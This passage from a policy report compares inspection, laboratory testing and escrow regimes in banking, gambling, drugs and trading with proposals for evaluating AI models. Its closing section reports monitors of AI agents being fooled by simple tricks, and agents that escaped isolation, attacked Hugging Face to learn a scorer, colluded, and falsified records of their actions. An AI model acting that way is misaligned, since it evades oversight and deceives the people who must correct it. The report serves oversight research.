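*The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2021) uses the way Italy's central bank selected banks for inspection to study the effects of inspections. After an inspection, banks reclassified more of their loans as bad, which suggests that they had been hiding losses. They temporarily cut lending, mainly to struggling firms, and later shifted credit towards more productive ones. *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending* (Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues, 2023) examines a series of inspections of loan portfolios in Portugal. Inspected banks became less likely to keep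 refinancing "zombie" firms that were no longer viable.

In 1983, the US regulator of savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans, moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of the supervisory staff did not move with it, and examinations in the region fell sharply. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) found in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* that the region's institutions then took more risks and failed more often than similar ones elsewhere. Texas also had an oil and property slump in those years, which makes the effect of losing examiners harder to isolate.

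Together, these studies are good evidence that visits uncover bad loans and restrain risky lending, but only indirect evidence about models, because the inspectors were mostly checking loans. *Supervision Matters* (2026), Columbia SIPA's summary of other US research, similarly reports that supervisors' ratings largely reflect public data, but that examiners add information outsiders do not have, and that being on site makes this information more valuable.

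On-site visits are of little use if supervisors lack the staff to make them or the will to act on what they find. In *A comparative review of worldwide on-site banking supervision trends*, Santoni, Rapalino and Nesti cite an International Monetary Fund study that ranked on-site inspection as the second-weakest supervisory technique in advanced economies, partly because of limited resources. Tarullo's *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* argues that supervision fell far short at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, and that such supervisory failures are likely to recur even under leaders who favour strict supervision. One reason is that the public and Congress have as much trouble monitoring supervisors as supervisors have monitoring banks.

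### Relying on the developer's own testers

The ECB now depends more on banks' validators. In March 2026, it announced that from October a bank could start using a significantly changed credit model soon after applying, if the bank's internal control function credibly confirmed that the model met the rules. Previously, the bank had to wait for an on-site investigation. The ECB conducted 74 such investigations in 2025, and banks' requests triggered more than 90% of them. It wants to focus more of its investigations on models that look risky.

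The ECB argues that banks' control functions have improved since its review, which found many weaknesses in validation. It also kept a safeguard. A bank can use a changed model before inspectors have examined it on site, but until then its risk weights cannot fall below 98% of their earlier level. In the mortgage example, a change that would cut the capital requirement from €20 million to €12.5 million could cut it only to €19.6 million before the inspection.

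An AI developer's internal safety team does much the same job as a bank's validators, so an outside evaluator could read its reports and repeat only the most important tests. This is practical only if the developer keeps the exact version of the model, the prompts, the settings and the scoring code. If nobody outside the developer can repeat the tests, the evaluator can confirm only that the safety team wrote a report. The evaluator should look first at any safety score that suddenly improves after a change of test or model, and run the old and new tests on the same model.

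As a possible counterpart to the 98% floor, a developer could release an updated model based on its own team's assessment but keep the previous version's safety filters and usage limits until an evaluator had repeated the main tests. The comparison is limited because a bank with too little capital can often raise more before anything goes wrong, whereas a model with an undetected dangerous ability can do harm on the day of its release. The evaluator should therefore repeat the tests for such abilities before release.

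Read-only access suits logs, test results and training records, but it would rule out steering and fine-tuning, which change the model. To allow these, a developer could let evaluators alter a separate copy of the model on the developer's servers while the version that serves customers stays read-only. The ECB looks for a similar separation at banks, checking whether a bank has installed and tested a new model in a *non-production environment*, a system that customers' business does not touch (ECB, *Supervision of internal models evolves with regulatory developments*, 2025).

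The inspection room would need changes to protect model weights. Bank inspectors work with internet access and shared drives, and they leave with copies. Evaluators would need one computer for email and notes and another for the model, with a strict limit on what could pass between them.

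## Sending a gambling machine to an accredited laboratory

The maker of a gambling machine normally sends the whole product to a laboratory, along with its *source code* (the program as the programmers wrote it) and the calculations behind the game, whereas bank inspectors study a risk model where the bank keeps it. The laboratory can run the machine as often as it likes, study how it works and take it apart. This comes closer to routine white-box testing than the other older industries' arrangements do.

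Two kinds of standard govern the work. GLI-11, published by the private testing company Gaming Laboratories International (GLI), covers casino gaming devices, including their hardware, random numbers, payouts and record-keeping. Each jurisdiction sets its own rules, but GLI says many use its standards as a starting point. The Maine Gambling Control Unit, for example, adopted version 3.0 of GLI-11 for bingo machines and reprints its standards in an appendix to the state's rules.

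ISO/IEC 17025 is an international standard for laboratories. Before accrediting a laboratory, an outside body checks that it has competent staff, sound test methods and reliable equipment, and that it protects its impartiality and its clients' secrets. Accreditation shows that a laboratory can carry out a test properly, but not that the test covers every way a machine could fail.

### What the maker sends

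GLI's *Composite Submission Requirements* (2020) calls for a machine that works the same way as the ones the maker will sell, including the internal wiring. For a new program, the maker sends two sets of the storage devices that hold it, digital copies, all the source code and any special tools needed for testing. The code should include notes on what each part does and a history of who changed it, when and why.

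The maker also sends calculation sheets for the *return to player*, the share of all bets that the game should pay back in the long run. If a player can choose between several kinds of bet with different prizes, each kind needs its own calculation. If the maker used a program for these calculations, it must also send the program's source code.

When the maker changes an existing game, it must describe the change and send the new source code for the entire program. Reviewers can then look for changes the maker did not mention.

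New Jersey treats a product as submitted only when all the documents, hardware and software have arrived. Under the New Jersey Administrative Code's *Submission requirements*, the maker must also tell the regulator immediately if it learns of a fault that could affect the game's results. An AI evaluator could ask for the same two rules. The first would help because a developer that supplies documents late can use up much of a short evaluation.

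### Reading the code and building the program

Reviewers follow the code from the random number to the prize. They may find an honest mistake, such as a prize table that lists 50 credits where the rules specify 500, or code that a game doesn't need, such as an instruction that checks the date.

To check that the machine runs the code the reviewers read, the laboratory *compiles* the source code (converts it into the file that the machine runs) and calculates a *hash* of the result. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and it almost certainly changes if even one character of the file does. If the laboratory's file and the maker's file have the same hash, the reviewers have read the right code.

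Laboratories sometimes use a *witnessed build*, in which the maker compiles the program at its own premises while laboratory staff watch and record the hashes. This requires more trust than a build by the laboratory, because a rigged computer could substitute another file while the staff watch the screen. GLI may also choose to read the source code at the maker's premises instead of at the laboratory.

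### Testing the random numbers

GLI analyzes a random number generator by reviewing its code, running statistical tests and checking that the tested files are the ones in the product. GLI gives the example of collecting 51 million draws from a game that draws five numbers from 1 to 49, with repeats allowed. Each number should appear about 5.2 million times, and chance would typically move that count by about 2,300. A number that came up 1% too often would appear about 52,000 extra times, which chance could not plausibly explain. Collecting the data can take from hours to months.

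However, a generator can produce evenly spread numbers that are easy to predict. Suppose each new number is the remainder after dividing 5 × (the last number) + 3 by 16. Starting from 1, this gives 8, 11, 10, 5 and so on. It produces every number from 0 to 15 once before repeating. Anyone who knows the rule and sees an 8 knows that an 11 comes next. Generators that use the same kind of rule with much larger numbers can pass many statistical tests, so the laboratory also needs to read the rule.

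For online games in Great Britain, the Gambling Commission's *Testing strategy for compliance with remote gambling and software technical standards* also requires the laboratory to research whether the random number generator has any publicly known weakness. The laboratory tests the numbers before and after the game converts them into cards or symbols, since an error in the conversion can make the game unfair even if the generator is good.

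### Why laboratories read the mathematics

The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026) requires a machine to have a theoretical payout of at least 75% on every bet it offers. A laboratory can check this much more quickly by calculating the payout than by playing the game many times.

Imagine a machine with three reels, each with 20 equally likely positions. There are 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 possible results.

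| Result | How many of the 8,000 | Prize, in bets | Contribution to payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sevens | 1 | 850 | 10.6% |
| Three bells | 125 | 20 | 31.3% |
| Three cherries | 512 | 8 | 51.2% |
| Anything else | 7,362 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 8,000 | | 93.1% |

A reviewer with the calculation sheet can check the 93.1% in minutes. Someone who only plays the game has to estimate it from results that vary enormously, because most spins pay nothing and one in 8,000 pays 850 bets. The standard deviation of a single spin is about 10 bets. After n spins, the 95% margin of error on the average payout is 1.96 × 10 / √n. To bring that down to 0.1 percentage points, or 0.001 of a bet, the tester needs

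n = (1.96 × 10 / 0.001)² ≈ 384 million spins.

At one spin every three seconds, nonstop, that would take more than 36 years. A computer that simulated 10,000 spins a second would finish in about 11 hours. Laboratories run such simulations because the mathematics describes the game the maker intended, and the program may differ from it. The Gambling Commission lets testers modify the software to play faster, provided they are confident that the changes do not affect the assessment of fairness. But a game with 20 kinds of bet might need 20 simulations, and halving the margin of error requires four times as many spins.

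Simulation also often misses rare events. A prize of 10,000 times the bet that comes up once in 10 million spins adds 0.1 percentage points to the payout, and a simulation of a million spins has about a one in ten chance of producing it at all. British test houses therefore use *emulation*, which forces the game to produce a rare result, to see whether it pays correctly. They also play the game by hand to check that what the player sees matches what the program does.

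None of this is likely to reveal a secret sequence of button presses that triggers a jackpot. An automatic player is unlikely to press the buttons in that order, and a tester can force a rare result only if they know it exists. The laboratory has a much better chance of finding the sequence by reading the code.

### What the certificate covers

In Nevada, the laboratory signs its certificate under penalty of perjury. The certificate identifies the exact version and settings tested, gives the dates, and explains any departure from the usual tests. It must describe the problems the laboratory found and how they were resolved, and list any modification the maker failed to declare. The laboratory also attests that the source code it reviewed produced software materially identical to the software it tested.

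GLI (2017) classifies its European certificates as *type approvals*, meaning that the laboratory tests a specimen and the approval covers the design. Regulators then need to check that machines in casinos run the certified program, which they can do using the hashes.

Nevada's standard method is the SHA-1 hash. In 2017, researchers created two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a dishonest maker could in principle prepare a harmless file for the laboratory and a rigged one for the casino. Nevada lets its regulator approve other methods, and GLI's options include SHA-256, which is safer for any new arrangement.

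### Nevada, New Jersey and Great Britain

The three jurisdictions ask similar questions about a machine but differ over who answers them.

| | Nevada | New Jersey | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Registered private laboratories; the state can test too | The state's own laboratory | Approved private laboratories; makers may test some lower-prize machines |
| Who allows release | The state | The state | The licensed company, after sending in a satisfactory report |
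| Who keeps the code | The laboratory, which may pass its records to the state if it stops this work | The state | The maker, with old versions kept for ten years |

Nevada changed its rules in 2012 to let registered private laboratories certify machines (Nevada Gaming Commission, 2012). According to an article on the website of the testing company BMM, the state's new job is to "watch the watchdog", with some of its staff auditing laboratories instead of testing games. Lewis Roca's *Nevada Gaming Control Board Issues Gaming Technology Approval Guidelines* (2024) reports that the Board has since committed to relying on the laboratories' results as far as possible.

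The state still approves the laboratories' test methods and may enter their premises at any time. It can demand up to two working models of a new machine, dismantle them and destroy components. It can also order a casino trial of up to 180 days before giving final approval.

New Jersey tests machines itself, in a slot machine laboratory where its Division of Gaming Enforcement employs engineers, statisticians and computer scientists. Under the New Jersey Administrative Code's *Testing of designated electronic gaming equipment*, the laboratory may destroy a prototype during testing, and makers do not get prototypes back unless the Division authorises it. Running a laboratory gives the state its own expertise, but the state must recruit and pay specialists whom makers and private laboratories also want.

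In Great Britain, a licensed company can release a new online game as soon as it has sent the regulator a satisfactory report from an approved laboratory. Minor updates that do not affect fairness need no outside test, though a laboratory audits the company's decisions every year. A January 2025 draft of the Gambling Commission's *Gaming machine testing strategy* lets makers test some lower-prize machines in-house if their testers are independent of their commercial staff. The system should bring products to market quickly, but it relies heavily on companies to classify their own updates honestly.

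### How long copies last, and who protects them

A Nevada laboratory must keep all its submission and testing documents, even if it stops certifying machines or goes out of business, unless it gives the documents to the state. The clause sets no end date. A general rule elsewhere in the regulation sets a five-year retention period for records "unless otherwise specified", so it is unclear whether a laboratory may ever delete a game's code. The laboratory must treat everything it receives as confidential, control access to it, and check the backgrounds of staff who test for Nevada. It may not subcontract the testing without permission. The regulation does not specify how strong the computer security must be.

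Britain is more specific about the laboratories' security. According to the Gambling Commission's *Test Houses*, they must have full ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation and meet selected requirements of ISO/IEC 27002, a standard for information security controls. The draft strategy for machines gives examples of good practice for makers that test their own games, such as logging every access to the master source code and giving programmers only the access they need for their jobs. The ten-year rule for old code applies to these makers, but the draft sets no such period for an outside laboratory's copy.

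New Jersey's Division also keeps all documents related to its testing. A maker that sells one game in several jurisdictions may therefore leave copies of its code with several laboratories and governments, and a thief could steal the code from any one of them.

### Three ways past the laboratory

Ron Harris was a programmer at Nevada's Gaming Control Board, where he examined machines for ways to cheat. In the early 1990s, he altered the programs of some slot machines so that they paid out when a player inserted coins in a particular sequence. He later used his knowledge of a keno game, in which players bet on which numbers a machine will draw, to predict its results. In January 1995, an accomplice won $100,000 at keno in Atlantic City. The casino became suspicious, which led investigators to Harris.

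Harris got past the controls because he helped run them, which gave him legitimate access to the code. He could win at keno without the machine malfunctioning. Nevada sent him to prison and barred him from its casinos. The state now requires private laboratories to check their employees' backgrounds and have colleagues review each employee's work. A background check would not stop someone with a clean record, as Harris had when he was hired, but a second reviewer might.

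Eddie Tipton was security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which ran draws for many US lotteries, and he wrote software for its drawing computers. An outside laboratory had certified the equipment. *Hacking Lottery Machines* (Schneier, 2016) quotes a news report that anyone who knew how could predict the random number generator's results on three dates a year, even though the machine had been through a security audit. Investigators caught Tipton because of a $16.5 million ticket from December 2010, which his associates tried to claim without revealing who had bought it.

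If the secret instructions were already in the program during the audit, statistical tests run on almost any day would have missed them, and only a careful reading of the code could have exposed them. If Tipton added them later, the auditors could not have found them, but comparing the program's hash with the certified one could have revealed the change. A laboratory needs both the code review and the hash comparison because it cannot know whether an insider will tamper with a program before or after the audit. The association later replaced its equipment and tightened control over who could handle it.

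In the third case, nobody altered the machines. A group in Russia worked out how the random number generators in some older slot machines operated. Its players filmed spins on their phones and sent the video to colleagues, who calculated the generator's position and signalled when to press the button. Casinos in Missouri noticed in 2014 that certain machines were paying out too much. Comparing hashes would not have exposed the scheme, because the machines were running the programs that laboratories had certified.

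Some regulators now require more than output that looks statistically random. *Gaming Device Control Programs*, published by Ontario's gambling regulator, AGCO, requires that nobody can feasibly compute a software generator's next number from its past ones. The generator must also regularly mix in randomness from an outside source. The requirement applies to newly developed programs submitted after 1 July 2020, so it does not by itself remove older machines from casinos, and their certificates show only that they met the standard in force at the time.

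### What would carry over to AI models

A gambling laboratory can read a game's code because programmers wrote each instruction for a purpose. Nobody wrote a model's weights that way, and no calculation sheet gives the probability that a model will help someone make a poison. Evaluators have better tools than questioning the model, but to estimate its overall failure rate they mostly have to prompt it repeatedly and count the failures, like testing a gambling machine by playing it.

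To show with 95% confidence that a model gives a dangerous answer to fewer than one prompt in a million, testers would need about three million prompts without a single failure. A model that failed on one prompt in a million would still pass that test about 5% of the time. The result would hold only for prompts like the ones sampled, and a person looking for a dangerous answer does not choose prompts at random. A model that changes its behaviour when it sees a password could also pass, just as a slot machine with a secret button sequence would.

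Rebuilding the product is also impractical for a leading AI model. Compiling a game is easy, but repeating the model's training could cost hundreds of millions of dollars and might not produce identical weights. A developer could instead save checkpoints and let the evaluator choose a short stretch of training to repeat. This would test whether the declared data and code produced the next checkpoint for that stretch, although small numerical differences would complicate the comparison. Calculating a hash of the finished weights is easy, since a 1 TB file takes about 17 minutes at 1 GB a second.

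Gambling laboratories also benefit from standards that change slowly. Britain consulted on new standards for gaming machines in 2025, confirmed them at the end of September 2026, and will phase them in between March 2027 and October 2028 (Evans, 2026, *Personal limits and real-time staff alerts to be mandatory*). By then, an AI developer will have replaced its models several times. Probes and fine-tuning tests have no agreed pass mark, and fixing one now could lock in a poor method.

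A regulator could still accredit laboratories for the parts of the work that are already settled, such as recording every run, repeating tests and protecting confidential material. For the rest, it could adopt Nevada's rule that a laboratory must consult the state before testing a new technology. It would then need its own technical staff to answer the laboratories' questions.

The laboratory's copy is the hardest part of this system to apply to AI, because a stolen model still works after the developer replaces it. A laboratory that kept every model it tested, as a Nevada laboratory keeps its submissions, would become an attractive target for thieves. But accreditation does not depend on having a copy. GLI's staff can already read code and watch a build at the maker's premises, and an accredited AI laboratory could likewise send its staff to the developer. The laboratory would keep its test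 code, its results and the hash of the weights, while the model would stay with the developer.

Two smaller Nevada rules would need little change to work for AI models. When the state's own laboratory evaluates a machine, it writes an explanation of how the machine works, and the maker must correct any errors and certify the explanation under penalty of perjury. An AI evaluator could write a similar account of how the developer trained the model and which safety filters it uses, and a senior employee of the developer could certify it. A maker that learns that an approved machine no longer meets the rules has three business days to report it, which may be too long when a developer discovers that a model has a dangerous ability.

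## Depositing a copy under secrecy

A gambling laboratory starts testing a game when the copy arrives. In other industries, companies hand over material that nobody may look at for years, or that only a regulator may read. People call three such arrangements "escrow", but they solve different problems.

In true escrow, nobody uses the copy until an agreed event releases it. A confidential file goes directly to the regulator, which reads it but keeps it secret even from customers who depend on it. A retained sample is part of a batch that a laboratory has tested. It is stored so that an investigator can later check what the laboratory received.

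### Source code held until something goes wrong

A company that buys business software usually doesn't receive the source code, and its own programmers cannot easily repair the program without it. The supplier deposits the code with an escrow agent and updates the deposit with each new version. A useful deposit also includes build instructions, any special tools, a list of components from other companies, and the necessary passwords.

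The contract lists the events that allow the agent to release the code, typically the supplier's bankruptcy or failure to maintain the software. When the customer claims that one has occurred, the agent tells the supplier, which has a fixed time to object. If the supplier objects, an arbitrator or court may have to decide. After a release, the customer can normally use the code only to maintain its own system.

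An agent who only stores the file cannot tell whether it is usable. The supplier may have sent an old version, left out a component, or encrypted the file with a password that only one former employee knew. Nobody discovers the mistake until the file is released, when the people who could correct it may be gone. A thorough agent therefore compiles the program from the deposit alone and compares the result with the version the customer uses.

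Codekeeper, which sells escrow services, reports that almost no deposits are complete or usable when it first checks them (*What the Fable 5 shutdown teaches every business that runs on AI*). The company benefits when unchecked deposits look bad, but the faults it describes are easy to make and hard to notice.

Some US states use escrow for voting machines. California requires makers to deposit the source code of vote-counting software before officials use the software. After a disputed count or a suspected hack, investigators can study the deposited code even if the maker has changed its own copy. In gambling, a laboratory's stored copy can serve the same purpose.

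North Carolina adopted a broad deposit rule for voting machines in 2005. The manufacturer Diebold objected that it had no right to hand over other companies' software in its machines, including Microsoft Windows. A judge declined to protect it from the rule's penalties, and Diebold left the state's market. An AI developer could face the same difficulty, because its models may run on software it licenses from others.

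### Drug master files

A drug maker often buys its active ingredient from a supplier that will not reveal its manufacturing process. The FDA needs to know that process before it approves the drug. Under federal regulation 21 CFR 314.420, the supplier can send the details directly to the FDA in a *drug master file*.

The FDA gives the file a number but does not approve it. The supplier then sends the FDA a letter authorising a particular drug maker to refer to the file, and the drug maker includes a copy of the letter in its own application. An FDA reviewer assesses the file only after this, as part of that application. The FDA explains any problem to the supplier, but tells the drug maker only that the file needs more information and on what general subject.

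A drug master file must list everyone who may refer to it and identify the pages each may rely on, according to FindLaw's *Drug master files*. Permission to refer to the file does not include permission to read it. The FDA applies its public disclosure rules, which protect trade secrets, to decide what the drug maker may see. If the supplier changes the process, it must notify every company on the list so that each can update its application.

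This arrangement lets the supplier keep its secrets from customers, who might become competitors, and one file can support many drugs. But the drug maker sells a product without knowing exactly how the supplier makes the main ingredient. The European counterpart, the active substance master file, reduces this problem by dividing the information into an open part and a restricted part.

| | Open part | Restricted part |
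|---|---|---|
| Who can read it | The drug maker and the regulator | Only the regulator |
| Manufacturing process | An outline of the steps | Full details, including the controls at critical steps |
| Quality | Likely impurities, test methods and how long the ingredient keeps | Evidence that the process works reliably |

The drug maker is legally responsible for the finished product, so the open part must contain enough information for the maker to judge whether the ingredient is suitable.

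Neither system guarantees that the few people who read the secret details will spot a danger. In 2018, regulators found a probable carcinogen, NDMA, in the blood-pressure drug valsartan. The Chinese supplier Zhejiang Huahai had probably introduced it by changing its manufacturing process in 2012. Regulators could read about the process but had not foreseen that it would produce NDMA, and the supplier's customers were not testing for it.

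### Samples kept from generic-drug tests

Before the FDA approves a generic drug, its maker usually has to show that it reaches the bloodstream in the same way as the brand-name product. A laboratory gives both to volunteers and compares the drug levels in their blood. A dishonest company can guarantee a match by sending the laboratory two samples of the brand-name drug, with one disguised as the generic.

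In 1989, an investigation into generic-drug companies that had bribed FDA reviewers grew into a wider scandal over false test data. Some companies had submitted results from testing the brand-name drug as results for their own version. Vitarine, for example, did this with the blood-pressure drug Dyazide. The blood measurements were genuine, so rechecking them would not have exposed the fraud, and investigators needed the capsules used in the test.

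The FDA introduced an interim rule in November 1990 and made it final in *Retention of Bioavailability and Bioequivalence Testing Samples* (1993). The company sends the laboratory enough of both products for the study and the reserve samples. The laboratory chooses at random which containers to use and keeps the rest in their original packaging. The company may not set the reserve samples aside itself, because it could then send one product for testing and a different one for storage.

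Whoever performed the study must keep the samples for at least five years after the drug's approval, or after the end of the study if the FDA does not approve the drug. Some laboratories argued that they had no suitable storage and that the manufacturer should keep the samples. The FDA refused because the manufacturer could swap or alter them. A laboratory may pay an independent third party to store the samples, and must transfer them to one if the laboratory goes out of business.

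Companies also objected that the drugs would deteriorate before the five years were over. The FDA replied that it mainly wanted to identify the product. A generic drug and its brand-name original usually contain different fillers and binders, which a chemist can still tell apart after the expiry date.

The FDA estimated the rule's total cost at about $100,000 a year for 360 applications, or less than $300 each. The rule originally required enough of each product to repeat all the standard quality tests five times. The agency later relaxed this requirement and now accepts, for some products, three units of each from every shipment (RAPS's *FDA trims reserve testing quantity requirements*).

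Many laboratories still fail to keep the samples. FDA's *Retention Samples* lists missing samples among inspectors' most common findings at testing sites. The FDA can reject an application if a company or laboratory refuses to hand over samples, but it cannot recover the evidence by doing so.

### Traders who would not hand over their code

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees markets in which computers place most of the orders. Faulty trading programs can quickly cause large losses. In 2012, a coding error cost the securities firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. In December 2015, the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT, which would have required many automated trading firms to keep their source code and a history of changes to it. Staff could have demanded the code without a subpoena or a vote by the commissioners, as JD Supra's *CFTC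 Approves Supplemental Proposal* explains.

The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), a revised proposal, stated that neither it nor the original proposal required firms to deposit their code with the agency or a third party. Many critics had thought firms would have to deposit it in a government database. The firms would keep the code, but the CFTC could ask for it.

The advocacy group Better Markets supported access because regulators would otherwise face "the impossible task of reconstructing manipulative algorithms from market data alone". Some firms replied that regulators would not understand the code, or that code alone would not explain a trade. The same program can behave differently when its settings or the market change. The CFTC responded by adding activity logs to the records firms would have to keep.

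The revised proposal also required the commissioners to vote before staff could obtain any code. Staff investigating a suspected offence would use a subpoena. For other work, such as explaining a sudden market disruption, they could use a formal demand known as a "special call".

In his 2016 *Statement of Dissent*, Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo argued that a special call would be no faster than a subpoena, since both required a vote. The main difference was that a subpoena gave the owner a chance to challenge the demand. He also warned that other governments would copy the rule and demand American technology companies' code.

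His security argument was harder to dismiss. Hackers had taken 21.5 million personnel records from a federal agency. A former employee of the OCC, a bank regulator, had copied thousands of files onto two thumb drives and could not find the drives. An industry lobbyist later said the CFTC's expertise was in futures rather than cybersecurity (Jim Hamilton's blog, 2017).

The two sides were closer on practical safeguards than their rhetoric suggested. The CFTC said its staff could read the code at the firm's premises or on computers with no network connection. Giancarlo wanted the rule to guarantee such protections and suggested that the agency also promise to return the code afterwards, but the revised text left the choice to the agency.

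The CFTC voted 3–2 in June 2020 to withdraw the whole proposal. Its *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) also rejected requiring firms to reveal their source code without a subpoena. The two dissenting commissioners thought the agency was discarding useful work on risk controls because parts of the proposal were unpopular.

Firms also opposed new registration duties and detailed technical requirements, so source code was not the only reason for the defeat. But the case shows the danger of asking for access and promising to settle security later. An AI regulator could avoid that mistake by stating in the rule where models will be examined, which copies are permitted and when they will be deleted. Relying on subpoenas would work badly, because evaluators need to test models before anyone suspects an offence.

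### Would escrow work for model weights?

Escrow services for model weights are already on sale. According to Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow*, a full deposit includes weights, earlier versions and training data. Such a deposit could help a customer whose small AI supplier goes bankrupt. A business that rents a leading model over the internet never receives the weights, so it needs the developer to agree to a deposit.

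A deposit is useful to a safety investigator mainly because it preserves the old version of a model. Suppose a chatbot gives someone dangerous instructions in March and the developer replaces the model in April. An investigator who would otherwise have only logs could use the March weights to repeat the conversation, read the activations and find out whether the failure was a rare accident.

Even with the weights preserved, investigators may not be able to find the fault in them. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that there is no generally effective way to detect backdoors, even with access to the weights. A preserved copy would still let investigators apply better methods when they become available.

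Most public proposals so far have concerned giving weights to the government or proving that the developer still has them. In September 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the US Congress. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to give the Energy Secretary their weights, code and training data on request. A developer that refused could not release the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

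MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomed the bill as a foundation for government oversight. Reason (2025) quoted the policy analyst Dean Ball, who called it "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The bill provides for classified testing but does not set out how officials must guard the weights or when they must delete them. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the bill does not specify what would then happen to the copies.

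*Proof of Retention*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a way to preserve old models without making another copy. The developer registers a fingerprint of the weights and regularly publishes a short mathematical proof that it still has the matching file. The post estimates that storage would cost about $10,000 over 30 years. It notes that Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its released models for at least as long as the company exists, but that outsiders cannot verify that it is doing so.

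Such proofs can work by random sampling. The developer divides the file into blocks, and an unpredictable public number selects some of them for each check. The developer must then return a result that it can calculate only if it has those blocks. If 1% of the blocks were missing, a check of 459 random blocks would include none of them only about 1% of the time, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ ≈ 0.01.

The proof would also work for a file of zeros, so, as the post acknowledges, an auditor must first confirm that the fingerprint belongs to a real model. The evaluator who tests the model is well placed to do this, for the same reason that a drug laboratory picks its own reserve samples. The developer must also keep the code and settings needed to run the model, or the weights could be as useless as an incomplete software deposit.

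*Proof of Retention* calls its method "strictly safer than escrow" because it creates no new copy. The method is safer against theft, but a proof cannot make a developer cooperate. If a developer went bankrupt, or deleted the weights after an accident and accepted the penalty, only a copy held elsewhere would survive.

Depositing a copy gives thieves a second target. If the developer and the escrow agent each face an independent 2% chance of theft every year, the annual chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98² = 3.96%, almost double the risk for the developer alone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping weights in a small number of places and warns that security against the most capable states could take many years to achieve.

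An escrow agent could reduce the danger by storing only an encrypted file on equipment with no network connection. The developer would encrypt the weights with a key K and generate a random number R of the same length. One trustee would receive R, and another would receive K ⊕ R, where ⊕ gives 1 for each bit where the two numbers differ and 0 where they match. Either share alone looks random, but combining them recovers the key, since R ⊕ (K ⊕ R) = K. A thief who attacked the deposit would need the file and both shares to read the weights.

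If either trustee lost a share, however, no one could read the deposit. Other schemes avoid this by letting, for example, any three of five trustees recover the key. Encryption also makes the deposit harder to verify. To check it, the evaluator could watch the developer encrypt the tested model, decrypt a trial copy on the developer's own machines, and compare its hash with the original's.

Testing a released model would be much harder than storing it. If each AI chip has 192 GB of memory, a 1 TB model needs at least six chips just to hold its weights. Full fine-tuning commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a model with a trillion weights would need 16 TB, or at least 84 chips. An ordinary escrow agent does not have this hardware, and an agent that acquired it would have to protect the weights on running servers as well as in a vault. An enclave that hid the weights from its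 operator would still need the chips.

The US Department of Energy, which runs some of the world's largest supercomputers, would be better equipped. For most investigations, though, it would be simpler to leave the old model on the developer's servers, check its hash and test it there. A deposit could then be released only in narrow cases, such as when the developer goes bankrupt, loses its own copy, or is found by a court to have refused a lawful examination.

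A confidential file seems more useful for information about how a developer trained and tested a model. Many companies build products on models they rent, and their regulators may need details that the developer will not give its customers. The developer could file these details once with a regulator and authorise each customer to refer to them, as ingredient suppliers do. The file could also have an open part, as in Europe, where customers could read about known weaknesses and unsuitable uses. It would not need to include the weights, but the regulator would still have to guard it closely because it would contain training methods that a rival could use.

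If a regulator wants weights in escrow, it could wait until the developer retires the model. The developer has its own reasons to keep the weights while it is still selling the model, and proofs of retention could show that it still has them. By the time of the deposit, publicly available models may be as capable as the retired one, which would make the copy less attractive to steal.

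## Placing evaluators inside an AI company

If the weights stay on the developer's servers, outside evaluators may have to work inside the company. In an *embedded assessment*, they do this with access like that of the company's staff, so they can test its live systems and question the people who built them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, carried out the first two embedded assessments in 2026. It did the second with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

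### Three weeks at Anthropic

AI companies increasingly use their own models as agents for long tasks such as programming, with little human supervision. Other models monitor the agents and flag anything suspicious. In March 2026, METR's David Rein spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of this monitoring and the security systems around it. According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave him substantial access to its internal systems and made staff available to answer questions.

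Rein found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. Some agent activity escaped the monitors, and simple tricks could reliably fool them. Anthropic fixed one fault within 24 hours of its discovery. Rein expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model, probably within days or weeks, but not all of them.

The models of the time were poor at finding such weaknesses. Rein gave them 16 good and 16 bad ideas for bypassing Anthropic's controls and asked them to tell the two apart. The best model scored 59%, a score that random guessing would match or beat about one time in five. A human researcher scored about 90% on a sample of 12. Much of Rein's confidence in the monitoring depended on the agents lacking details of how it worked, but a model trained on the relevant code would have those details.

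Anthropic received a 26-page report, and some of Rein's METR colleagues saw a redacted version. METR published more detailed findings in May. The review showed that an outsider can find faults the company's staff had missed. Because one person examined only part of the system, and only once, it gives just a rough idea of how many faults remain. Rein guessed that there were at least 5 to 20 more basic ones.

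### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a set of exercises, some of which were impossible to solve as intended. Agents looking for a way to cheat broke out of their isolation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then invited two METR employees and one from Redwood to investigate the agents' behaviour.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified small parts of the record of their actions.

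OpenAI set the investigation period (26 June to 13 July) and agreed seven questions with the evaluators, including what the agents did, why they did it and whether they hid it. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's own 37-page account covered a longer period, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

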